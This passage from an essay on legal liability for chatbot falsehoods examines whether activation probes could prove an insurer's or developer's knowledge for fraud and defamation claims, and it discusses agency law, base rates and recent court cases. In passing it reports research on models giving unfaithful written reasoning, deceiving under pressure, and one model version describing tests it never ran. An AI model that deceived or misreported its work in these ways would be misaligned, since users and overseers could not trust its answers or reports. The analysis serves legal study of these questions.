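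This makes errors harder to catch, but it might help a plaintiff who alleges fraud. A probe that follows the model's judgment would measure something closer to belief, though the plaintiff would still have to connect that judgment to the company.

The drawback is that such a probe misses confident mistakes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The two names appear together so often in the training data that the model produces the false answer in much the same way as it would recall a true one. On one Llama model, detection methods had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.69 for errors like this, at best modestly better than guessing. The range was 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without a strong association behind them.

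About one in six of that model's false answers were in the hard-to-detect group. If most home policies in a chatbot's training data allowed 60 days, its answer about 45 days could also be in that group. A low score would then show only that the model had made a common association.

### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into a question. The models usually adopted the suggestion and then wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both are older models, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

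The steps a model writes out can also differ from how it reached a correct answer. A model may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of numbers of about that size. When asked how it had added them, it gave the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

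An insurer could offer the chatbot's written reasoning in its defense. Suppose the chatbot wrote that it had checked the vacancy clause and concluded that 45 days was fine. That looks like an honest mistake, but the customer's hopeful phrasing ("I assume I'm still covered?") may have caused the answer, even though the chatbot never mentioned it. An expert can test this by asking again in neutral words and seeing whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues want checks of this kind before anyone relies on written reasoning as an explanation, though they would keep using it for communication and monitoring.

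### What one flag proves

Suppose the insurer has a fairly good probe that flags 60 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of true ones. How likely a flagged answer is to be false depends on the base rate, which is how often the chatbot is wrong overall.

The probe flags 60 percent of false answers and 2 percent of true ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 answers are false, it flags 60 of the 100 false answers and 198 of the 9,900 true ones, so only 60 of the 258 flagged answers, or about 23 percent, are false. If 10 percent are false, it flags 600 of the 1,000 false answers and 180 of the 9,000 true ones, so 600 of the 780 flagged answers, or about 77 percent, are false.

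In general, if *p* is the share of all answers that are false, *c* the share of false answers the probe catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

chance that a flagged answer is false = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

The table compares this probe with one that has the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured. They measured those rates for single details, and the comparison assumes the same rates hold for whole answers.

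| Share of all answers that are false | Flagged answers that are false (60% caught, 2% false positives) | Flagged answers that are false (65% caught, 10% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 6% |
| 3% | 48% | 17% |
| 10% | 77% | 42% |
| 30% | 93% | 74% |

In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a disputed fact is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50 percent. Some issues require "clear and convincing" evidence, which courts don't quantify but lawyers often put at around 75 percent. A single flag from the insurer's probe is weaker evidence when fewer of the chatbot's answers are false. By itself, a flag would meet the lower standard only if more than about 3 percent of the answers were false, and the higher standard only if more than about 9 percent were.

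In the insurance example, though, the calculation matters because it shows what the insurer could infer from the flag at the time, not because anyone needs a probe to prove that the answer was false. With a base rate of 1 percent, an employee who saw the flag could reasonably have thought that the answer was probably true, so it would be hard to argue that the flag alone gave the employee knowledge that it was false. But the employee would also have had reason to think the answer was 23 times as likely to be false as an average one, which might be a good reason to check it.

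A plaintiff who wants to prove that the model was deceiving the customer has a harder task, because no document settles the matter. The relevant base rate is then how often the model deceives, which varies widely between models. In Zhang and colleagues' pressured tasks, the judge found deception in 25 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in none of Claude Opus 5's 472. The same score could therefore be strong evidence of deception by Gemini but very likely a false alarm for Claude.

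Courts weigh all the evidence together, so a flag that proves little alone can still help. If the chatbot reliably says "30 days" when asked for the limit directly, that answer and the flag together are stronger evidence than either alone. But two probes trained on the same examples will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second flag may add very little. Trying many probes also raises the chance of a false flag. If an expert tries 20 independent probes that each have a 2 percent false-positive rate, the chance that at least one will flag a true answer is 33 percent.

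The insurer can't rely much on an unflagged answer either. This probe misses 40 percent of false answers, so if 10 percent of all answers are false, about 4 percent of the answers it does not flag are false.

### What a pattern of flags proves

A log of many scores can show that a product has a problem even when no single score shows that a particular answer was false. Suppose customers ask the chatbot 400 questions about empty houses. If every answer were true, a 2 percent false-positive rate would mean about 8 flagged answers. The log has 124, far too many to be due to chance.

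If 200 of the 400 answers were false, the probe would flag 60 percent of the false answers (120) and 2 percent of the true ones (4). From 124 flags, the insurer can therefore estimate that about half of the answers on this subject are probably false. A flagged answer about empty houses has a 97 percent chance of being false, compared with 23 percent across all subjects, where the base rate is 1 percent.

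All of this assumes that the probe's error rates hold for questions about empty houses, and they may not. If the probe reacts to the wording of exclusions and wrongly flags 31 percent of true answers on this subject, it would produce the same 124 flags even if every answer were true. Nobody can tell from the scores which explanation is right, but an employee could find out in an afternoon by comparing 50 of the flagged answers with the policy.

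The pattern would be good evidence that the chatbot was unreliable about vacancy limits and that the insurer's records contained a warning. It would be much weaker evidence that the model registered its answer to this customer as false, which a plaintiff would need to show to treat the model's knowledge as the company's.

In version 2, perhaps only the developer can see the pattern, and probably nobody there has read the insurer's policy. The insurer has the policy but not the scores, so neither company can do the check without the other's help.

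## Whether the model's knowledge is the company's knowledge

A company has no mind, so courts work out what it knew from what its people knew. Suppose an expert proves that the insurance chatbot's activations marked its answer about the empty house as false, but nobody at the insurer knew the answer was false. To show that the insurer knew, the customer needs a legal rule that connects the activations, or a score computed from them, to the company.

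To decide whether the model's knowledge is the company's, lawyers could treat the model like an employee, combine what different people knew, look for one responsible person who knew, or treat the score as a file the company had but didn't read. The choice matters because these rules group the four versions of the insurance example differently.

### The model as an employee

When an employee or other agent knows something relevant to the job, the law usually treats the employer (the "principal") as knowing it too, which is called imputation. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott 2003) gives the example of an art collector, Isabella, who hires Bernard to sell a painting. Bernard tells the buyer it is a Vermeer, knowing it is a nineteenth-century forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine, but the law treats her as knowing what he knew, and the buyer can sue her for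 fraud. Bernard had a duty to tell her about the forgery, and she bears the consequences even though he didn't.

If the chatbot takes Bernard's place, the customer seems to have an easy case, since the vacancy limit is plainly relevant to its job of answering questions about cover. But the insurer would then have known in all four versions. Imputation depends on what the agent knew, so a score is only evidence of that knowledge, and an expert can supply the evidence years later. In version 4, the insurer would have "known" something that no human being could have told it at the time.

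Agency law also makes it harder to treat a model's knowledge as the company's. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the American rules, agency arises when one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. A program can't consent, and the *Restatement* classes it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law on software contracts, defines an "electronic agent", but Kleinberger (2011) calls that label oxymoronic. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would use it to list harms for engineers to prevent with technical controls, rather than with the incentives and penalties that work on people.

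The best argument for ignoring the obstacle is that a company shouldn't escape liability by automating. DeMott quotes the agency scholar Peter Watts, who warns that without imputation a business would have a "perverse incentive" to act through agents and use their failures to communicate as a defense. Software creates the same incentive. If a clerk who knew the limit had lied to the customer, the insurer would face a fraud claim, and it seems odd that it could avoid that claim by replacing the clerk with a model.

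Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies a gap that imputation could fill. Negligence law generally doesn't protect strangers against purely financial losses. If a famous trader carelessly lets a talking parrot escape, someone who loses money following its stock tips can't sue the trader. Under current doctrine, a developer whose model cheats a stranger out of money is in much the same position. Holding the developer liable for the model's "fraud" would change that. Ramakrishnan sees no conceptual problem with this, because a system that pursues ends in service of its goals can intend something in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

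On the other side, an employee can report what they know, but nobody receives a report of what a model's activations contain. DeMott justifies imputation partly by the reasons agents have to stay silent. Bernard earns his commission only if the sale goes through, and he may suspect that Isabella would rather not hear about forgeries. Imputation stops her from benefiting from such an arrangement, and the buyer doesn't have to prove that it existed. The chatbot isn't keeping a secret from the insurer in this way, and until someone builds a probe, the insurer can't get the information by asking for it.

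A probe is a channel through which a person can learn what the model's activations represent. The comparison with an employee is therefore most convincing in version 1, where the insurer received the score, and in version 3, where the insurer closed the channel. It is least convincing in version 4, where no channel existed. Under imputation, these differences don't matter, which is a good reason to doubt that it is the right rule.

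Even a court that accepted the comparison would have to decide what the model knew at the relevant moment. A principal is not charged with knowledge the agent has forgotten. In *Constant v. University of Rochester* (1889), which DeMott discusses, a lawyer had handled a mortgage for one client and later acted for the university in acquiring the same property. The mortgage papers were still in his office, among the paid-off ones. New York's highest court required clear proof that the knowledge was present in his mind during the second transaction. An internal signal could supply this kind of proof, which is hard to get for a human agent. A right answer from the model to a plain question would not be enough, because it shows only that the model had stored the information.

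Where an agent learned a fact can also matter. In an English case from 1884, a company secretary learned of a claim on the company's shares at a relative's funeral, and the court refused to impute his knowledge to the company because he wasn't there on company business. Most American courts would impute it, unless he had a duty to keep it confidential. A rented model acquired most of its knowledge before the insurer rented it, so the English approach would exclude much of that knowledge. It would not exclude the 30-day limit if the model got it from a policy that the insurer had loaded.

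Ramakrishnan's main objection is that the model's state is the wrong thing to examine. He imagines a chatbot that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court might call the model careless. If it took the answer from a faulty database the developer attached, the model may have done nothing wrong, but the developer may be just as much to blame. The insurance example has the same problem. An insurer that carelessly loaded an old policy with a 60-day limit would have an honest chatbot and no guilty knowledge to impute, while an insurer that loaded the right policy could face a fraud claim.

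Ramakrishnan thinks models can have intentions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the opposite premise but reach a similar conclusion. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, and that a rule requiring intention could let the companies using them escape liability. They prefer objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Like Ramakrishnan, they don't want a case to depend on a finding that the software had a guilty mind.

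### Adding up what different people know

Large companies can divide work so finely that no single employee knows enough to be guilty. The best-known response is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks that were each below the limit and received a single cash sum above it. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

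The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The First Circuit upheld the conviction. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a student brief of the case, a company's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal obligations can also show that it acted willfully.

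The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the same idea in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* The company (SAIC) had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while also working for businesses with an interest in the subject. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government, because SAIC had certified that it had no such conflicts of interest. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what employees and agents knew into "one collective pool of information". They found against SAIC, and the verdict came to $6.49 million, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011).

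The D.C. Circuit threw out the verdict because it thought the jury instruction let the government prove guilty knowledge from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have spoken to each other. Congress had extended the statute to deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not to honest mistakes. The court still held that the jury could have found that particular employees knew of the conflicts, so it sent the case back for a new trial.

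The two decisions conflict in their reasoning, but they involved different claims. The bank had failed to perform a duty the law placed on it as an institution, while SAIC was accused of lying. A fraud claim over a chatbot's answer is closer to the claim against SAIC.

The insurance example also shows why pooling fits badly with fraud. In version 1, suppose an analyst saw the chatbot's answer and its high score but had never read the policy, while an underwriter knew the 30-day limit but never saw the log. Together they knew that the answer was false, but they would have known this without the score, because the analyst saw the answer and the underwriter knew the limit. Somebody at an insurer nearly always knows what its policies cover. If courts pooled knowledge in fraud cases, almost any wrong answer that a second employee happened to see would count as a lie, and the internal signal would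 add nothing. In version 2, the pool wouldn't even include the score, because pooling covers only a corporation's own employees and agents, not its supplier's.

A company that runs several models can also divide information between them. Ramakrishnan describes a user whose conversation with one chatbot indicates that she is suicidal. A week later, another of the company's chatbots, with no record of that conversation, gives her dangerous information. Neither model has everything it would need to be at fault. He argues that the number of models is irrelevant, and that a court should ask whether the developer could and should have monitored for such signs. An insurer might have one model that searches policy documents and another that talks to customers. If the first found the 30-day limit but the second never received it, the fault would lie in how someone connected them.

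### Looking for a person who knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court avoided the question of what software knows by asking what its programmer knew. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case market data ran out. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut its platform off from outside prices, and the platform automatically bought ether for some customers at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

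Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known the buyers were making a mistake. No human at B2C2 had been watching. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades happened. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if data went missing and had not expected anyone to buy at it by mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

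B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it did only what its programmer had told it to do, and the trial judge limited his reasoning to software of that kind. The developer's engineers trained the chatbot's model, and someone at the insurer wrote the system prompt and loaded the policy, but none of them chose the answer about the empty house. If a court looked only at what these people knew when they set up the chatbot, it would usually find that they knew it made mistakes but not that it would make this one. The result would be different if the insurer had used the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to reassure customers whatever the policy said. Neither this approach nor Mance's test needs the internal signal, but Mance's test would be easier for the customer to meet, since any competent claims handler who saw the answer would know it was wrong.

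In American defamation law, too, the knowledge must belong to a person. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that it could have found by checking stories in its own files. The Supreme Court held that having the stories on file didn't show that the *Times* knew the advertisement was false. The plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing it had the required state of mind. Adams applies the modern form of this rule, under which the plaintiff must prove what those individuals knew or doubted, not just that the organization had the information. Starbuck might therefore have to prove that his letters reached the staff who police Gemini's outputs.

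With a chatbot, it isn't obvious who those people are. The manager who approved the launch is responsible in one sense but never saw the answer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* why this makes a case difficult. Like Volokh, they look to the company's state of mind, not the software's, but they distinguish general from specific knowledge. A company may be liable if it knows its software regularly produces a particular false statement and does nothing, but knowing that the software sometimes produces false statements may not be enough. Courts have drawn a similar line in copyright cases, where a website operator's general awareness that users upload infringing videos didn't count as knowledge of any particular video.

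Internal signals could help a plaintiff prove specific rather than general knowledge, because each score applies to a particular answer. If the employee who runs the insurer's chatbot notices a cluster of flags on questions about empty houses and confirms that the answers are wrong, they know about a specific false statement. If they then leave the chatbot running, the customer doesn't need to show that the model knew anything. DeMott gives the example of a seller who commits fraud by showing a buyer a printed catalog, knowing that it wrongly attributes a painting to Vermeer.

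A chatbot answers within seconds, however, so unless the insurer holds flagged answers for review, nobody can read the score before the customer reads the answer. An employee who sees the flag the next morning still learns, about five weeks before the pipe bursts, that the answer may be false. But the customer will usually need flags from earlier conversations to prove what a responsible person knew when the chatbot gave the answer.

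This approach distinguishes the four versions better than imputation does. In version 1, the customer has a good case if a responsible employee read and understood the scores. In version 2, anyone who did so works for the developer. In version 3, the case depends on whether the employee who switched off the probe suspected enough to be willfully blind. In version 4, nobody had the relevant knowledge.

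### The score as an unread file

Version 1 leaves open whether anyone read the score. If nobody did, the insurer resembles the *Times* in *Sullivan*, which had contradictory stories in its files. The case suggests that an unread log does not count as knowledge, at least for a defamation claim by a public figure.

Finding an error takes much less work with a log of scores than with a newspaper's archive. To discover the errors in the advertisement, someone at the *Times* had to think of checking it, find the right stories and compare them. A probe attaches its warning to the suspect answer, which makes it harder to excuse the insurer for not looking. But a logged warning doesn't mean that anyone saw it, and someone would still have had to check the policy to find out whether the warning was right.

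DeMott distinguishes between people who know a fact, people who have "reason to know" it because it follows from other facts they know, and people who "should know" it because they had a duty to find out. An estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building, and understands what they mean, has reason to know that it probably has termites. An agent who never inspects the building doesn't have reason to know this, but should know it if inspecting the building was part of the job.

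An employee who reads the log is like the agent who saw the sawdust. How much the employee has reason to know depends on the probe's error rates and on whether the flags cluster on one subject. If nobody reads the log, the insurer at most should have known, which can be enough for negligence but not for fraud.

Mihailis Diamantis goes further in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), arguing that the law must sometimes treat companies as knowing information stored on their servers, or they will escape liability as algorithms replace employees. He adapts the "extended mind" thesis in philosophy, which holds that a mind can include outside aids that serve as memory or carry out reasoning. In the standard example, a man with memory loss writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. On this view, he knows a museum's address before he looks it up in the notebook.

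The theory works well for a database that a company uses every day. A bank whose software checks a customer's balance before approving each payment can't sensibly claim not to know the balance just because no employee looked at it. The theory works less well for the insurer's log. The man's notebook counts because he consults it and trusts it, but the insurer did neither with the scores and relied on the chatbot's answers, not its activations. If the insurer had used the scores, for example to decide which conversations to show in its advertising, Diamantis's argument would be much stronger, because a company shouldn't be able to profit from information and then deny having it when a customer sues.

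American agency law distinguishes an agent's knowledge from a notification, which is a message someone sends to affect legal rights. DeMott explains that a notification is effective once it reaches an agent with authority to receive it, even if the agent never passes it on. A formal complaint to the insurer's legal department could qualify as a notification, but a line the insurer's own software writes to a log probably couldn't, because nobody sent it to anyone.

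### When the developer has the score

In version 2 the developer has the score and the insurer has the policy, and the developer's knowledge can't easily be imputed to the insurer. It would count as the insurer's if the developer were the insurer's agent, but a company that sells access to a model on standard terms usually doesn't act under its customers' control. Calling the insurer the developer's agent, on the grounds that it distributes the developer's product, wouldn't help either. DeMott explains that courts generally don't impute a principal's knowledge to an agent, because agents would then be liable whenever their principals knew more than they did.

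So the developer's score probably doesn't give guilty knowledge to an insurer that never saw it. The insurer could still be liable for carelessness if it owed its customers a duty to check the chatbot's answers and left the checking to the developer. Under the rule DeMott describes, the developer's failure to check would then count against the insurer, even if no knowledge were imputed to it.

The customer could sue the developer instead, but that would raise the same questions. A score among millions in the developer's records is like an unread file unless a responsible employee looked at it. An employee who did look would see only that a probe had flagged a sentence about a policy they had never read. They would have much less reason to think the sentence was false than someone at the insurer who saw the same flag and could check the sentence against the policy in a minute.

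The contract between the developer and the insurer could change the result. If it requires the developer to send warnings to a named person at the insurer, a warning about vacancy questions reaches someone who can check it. If the contract also makes those warnings formal notices, the insurer will find it hard to argue that the named person never opened them. If the developer doesn't send the required warnings, it has broken the contract, but the insurer still hasn't learned anything.

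The split also depends on where the model runs. An insurer that downloads an open model can measure the activations itself, and the developer may never see the conversation. Ramakrishnan argues that once someone else controls a model, it can't be acting as its developer's agent. When one company both trains the model and runs the chatbot, it has both the score and the answer, but different departments may hold them. If so, a plaintiff would have to show that the score reached the people responsible for the answers, or persuade a court to follow *Bank of New England* and combine the departments' knowledge.

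## Fraud and defamation: claims that need knowledge or serious doubt

An internal signal could help a plaintiff most in claims of fraud and defamation of a public figure, because both depend on what the defendant believed. An insurer that was merely careless, even very careless, is liable for neither.

### What fraud requires

To win a fraud claim, the customer has to prove that:

1. the insurer made a false statement about something that mattered to the customer's decision;
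2. the insurer had scienter, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recognized that it had no belief in it or basis for it;
3. the insurer meant the customer to act on the statement;
4. the customer justifiably relied on it;
5. the customer lost money as a result.

The 30-day limit in the policy establishes the first point, and the $40,000 bill establishes the last. Reliance shouldn't be hard to prove either, since a defendant who lied can't usually complain that the victim failed to check. The parties would mainly dispute scienter and intent. A fraud claim can still be worth pursuing, because a fraud verdict may bring punitive damages, and courts rarely let a company use the small print to escape liability for its own fraud. But many American states require clear and convincing evidence of fraud, which is a higher standard than the ordinary civil one.

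The classic case on scienter is *Derry v Peek* (1889). Parliament had allowed a company in Plymouth, England, to run trams with horses, and with steam if a government department, the Board of Trade, agreed. The directors treated that agreement as a formality and told investors that the company had the right to use steam. The Board refused for most of the line, the company collapsed, and a shareholder sued for fraud. The House of Lords ruled for the directors because they had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell said that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He regarded the reckless speaker as someone who has no real belief in the statement. Poor grounds for a belief can be evidence that the speaker never held it, but an honest belief is not fraud even if it is foolish.

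If an insurer's staff loaded an old policy with a 60-day limit, thinking it was current, the insurer would be in the same position as the directors.

Most American courts use a similar test, from section 526 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A false statement is fraudulent if the person who makes it:

- (a) knows or believes that it is false;
- (b) lacks the confidence in it that they state or imply; or
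- (c) knows that they lack the basis for it that they state or imply.

Researchers have observed models doing something like each of these. A model that registers the 30-day limit and answers yes anyway resembles the speaker in (a), and one that guesses in a confident tone resembles the speaker in (b). The early version of Mythos 5.1 that described tests it had never run resembles the speaker in (c).

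### Sounding more certain than one is

Overstated confidence most closely matches how language models go wrong. Their training rewards guessing, and they usually state a guess in the same tone as a fact. If the insurance chatbot answers "Yes, you're covered" while its internal certainty is low, the gap between the confidence it expresses and its internal equivalent of confidence can be measured.

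This form of fraud also requires a weaker signal than knowledge does. If 1 percent of answers are false, an answer flagged by the insurer's probe has a 23 percent chance of being false, so a clerk who reads the flag doesn't know that the answer is false. But "Yes, you're covered" implies more than 77 percent confidence, at least when the customer is about to leave a house empty because of it. A clerk who had that doubt and hid it could be committing fraud.

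Section 526, however, concerns the confidence of the person who makes the statement, and a low reading inside the chatbot doesn't mean that anyone at the insurer had doubts. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of an English bungalow knew about its history of subsidence, and his agent, who didn't know, recommended it to the buyers. The Court of Appeal found no fraud, because two innocent states of mind can't be combined to make a dishonest one. The underwriter who knows the 30-day limit and the chatbot that gives the wrong answer are in much the same position, unless a court is willing to treat the chatbot's own state as dishonest.

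A stronger claim for the customer would be that people at the insurer implied more confidence than they had. Suppose managers read the log, see the cluster of flags on questions about empty houses, and confirm that about half of those answers are wrong. The insurer still promises "reliable answers about your cover" on its website and still instructs the chatbot, in the system prompt, never to hedge. Those managers don't know what the chatbot will tell this customer, but they know it shouldn't answer any question about empty houses with an unqualified yes. The probe misses 80 of the 200 false answers and correctly passes 196 of the 200 true ones, so even an unflagged answer has a 29 percent chance of being false.

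The insurer would point to its disclaimer, perhaps a warning under the chat window that answers may contain mistakes. The warning does lower the confidence the chatbot implies, but it appears under every answer, including the thousands that are almost certainly right, so customers can't learn from it that answers on this subject are much less reliable than the rest. A court could reasonably decide that managers who knew this had still implied too much confidence.

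Someone can also commit fraud by staying silent after learning that their earlier statement was false and that the other person is still relying on it in a transaction between them. An employee who reads the flag the next morning and confirms the error might therefore have to warn the customer, who still has weeks to ask a neighbor to turn off the water. But a court might not treat the customer's trip as part of a transaction with the insurer.

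### Intent to induce reliance

A plaintiff who proves scienter still has to prove that the defendant meant people to act on the statement. This seems easy, because the insurer put the chatbot on its website so that customers would use its answers, and the *Restatement* extends liability to people the speaker merely has reason to expect will act on the statement.

The difficulty is finding one person who had both the intent and the doubt. The marketing director wanted customers to trust the chatbot and thought it worked. The analyst who saw the scores had doubts but wasn't trying to get anyone to rely on it. A court that refuses to combine what several employees knew, as the D.C. Circuit did, will probably also refuse to combine one employee's doubt with another's intent. The claim is stronger against the managers who read the log and kept the promise on the website, because they had both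 the doubt and the intent.

Internal signals are little help here. A deception feature can be active without any aim to deceive, as when Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of 492. Even good evidence that the model's answer was aimed at stopping the customer from canceling would not show whether the insurer intended that. An instruction in the system prompt to "reassure customers who seem likely to leave" would be far more useful to a plaintiff, and a jury could understand it without an expert.

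Defamation does not require that the speaker intended readers to act on the statement, or that the person suing relied on it.

### Actual malice and serious doubts

A public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, which does not require ill will. It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court explained recklessness in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read on television a union member's accusations that implicated a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, in taking money. St. Amant had done nothing to check them. The Court held that failing to check the accusations did not by itself show recklessness, even if a prudent person would have investigated first. Thompson needed evidence that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of what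 he was publishing.

The Court did not let defendants win just by swearing that they believed the story. A jury can infer serious doubts if the speaker made the story up, the story is wildly improbable, or there are obvious reasons to distrust the informant. In an earlier case, the Court had described the required state of mind as a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably false.

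The actual malice test is close to the one for fraud, but it requires serious doubt, whereas a mild doubt that the speaker hides can be enough for fraud. The table applies both tests to an employee who reads and understands the probe's record before an answer goes out. The last two columns are estimates, because courts don't attach percentages to these standards.

| What the employee has seen | Chance that the answer is false | Less confident than a flat "yes" implies? | Serious doubts? |
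|---|---|---|---|
| One flag, with nothing known about the subject | 23% | Probably | Probably not |
| The pattern on empty houses, but no score for this answer | About 50% | Yes | Probably |
| The pattern, and a flag on this answer | 97% | Yes | Yes |

If nobody reads the record, the plaintiff can't prove that anyone doubted the statement, however high the probe's score. The plaintiff also has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and a dispute over the probe's error rates could easily prevent that.

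### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025, a Georgia court became the first American court to rule on actual malice in a chatbot case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts the facts. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, who hosts nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl suspected the answer was wrong, and within 90 minutes he knew it was invented. Walters sued OpenAI, and the court ruled for the company without a trial.

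Walters lost on nearly every issue. The court found that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings and had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

To show actual malice, Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could make things up. The court was not persuaded and said, as quoted by Adams, that Walters had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters didn't offer an expert of his own.

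If OpenAI had been running a probe that logged a high score for the sentence about embezzlement, the court could not have relied on OpenAI having no way of knowing. The score might also have been quite reliable, because the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's information, and when a model summarizes a document it has never seen, most of the details are made up. But for the same reason, OpenAI wouldn't have needed a probe. Checking whether the model had the document would have been enough.

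Walters would have needed to show that someone responsible for ChatGPT had read scores like this one and seriously doubted the chatbot's summaries of lawsuits, not just that the scores were available. If a manager had received a report on the problem and done nothing, a jury might have had to decide whether the manager had such doubts. A log of ignored warnings would also have given Walters evidence to counter the expert's account of OpenAI's efforts. He would still have lost, because Riehl didn't believe the answer and Walters wasn't harmed.

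Goldman reads the opinion as implying that a company taking steps against hallucination can never have actual malice. If the opinion does imply that, it goes too far. A newspaper with excellent fact-checkers can still print a story its editor thinks is false, and the newspaper's general standards don't change what the editor believed about that story.

### Starbuck v. Google

Walters lost after both sides had gathered evidence, while Starbuck has so far only had to show that his complaint describes a case he might be able to prove.

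Starbuck says his trouble with Google began in 2023, when its chatbot Bard wrongly tied him to a white supremacist. That December he complained in a post on X and tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Adams, a Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. He sent letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025.

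He is suing over 22 outputs that came after the letters. Seventeen date from August 2025, one from September and four from October. Five appeared on August 14, two days after the second letter. Some claims recur, such as the one that he took part in the January 6 riot, which appears four times in two weeks. Others are new, such as the October 17 claim that he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. According to *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, in the ABA Journal, a Google spokesperson told reporters that most of the claims related to Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with a suit over 22 outputs from 2025.

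Google argued that Starbuck hadn't said what was in his letters, and that he had sent them to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for Gemini. Neither side had given the court the letters. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same false claims and reached the people who police Gemini's outputs, and that those people might then have done nothing. That was enough in Delaware, where a complaint survives if success is "reasonably conceivable", which Adams explains as a question of what is possible, not what is probable. Federal courts apply a stricter test, requiring a claim to be plausible. Delaware's rules are "unusually permissive", according to the description of Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the case.

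Adams expressly avoided the new legal issues, and Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. The decision therefore only weakly supports the idea that a company is to blame for what its model registers. It does show that a plaintiff who can point to letters can get far enough to make Google hand over evidence.

Adams notes that Gemini allegedly invented sources for its claims, and that courts have accepted invented sources as evidence of actual malice. That reasoning needs more care with a model, because a reporter who invents a source knows it, but a model's invention may show something about the model without anyone at Google having noticed. Even if an internal reading marked the sources as fabricated, Starbuck would still have to show that someone at Google had the required state of mind.

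### The chatbot's "admission"

Starbuck alleges that Gemini admitted it was engineered to be biased against him. Google asked the court to disregard the admission and infer that manipulative prompts had produced it. Judge Adams refused, because on a motion to dismiss a court has to draw inferences in the plaintiff's favor. She allowed that Gemini might be able to examine its own design, and might have found the bias and reported it accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before anyone had gathered evidence.

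The same word appears in the summary of Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute article whose subtitle asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". Volokh had dismissed the allegation on the day Starbuck sued, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He called the supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubted that they were even evidence of the facts. He took the ignored warnings much more seriously and thought they might be enough if Starbuck could prove them.

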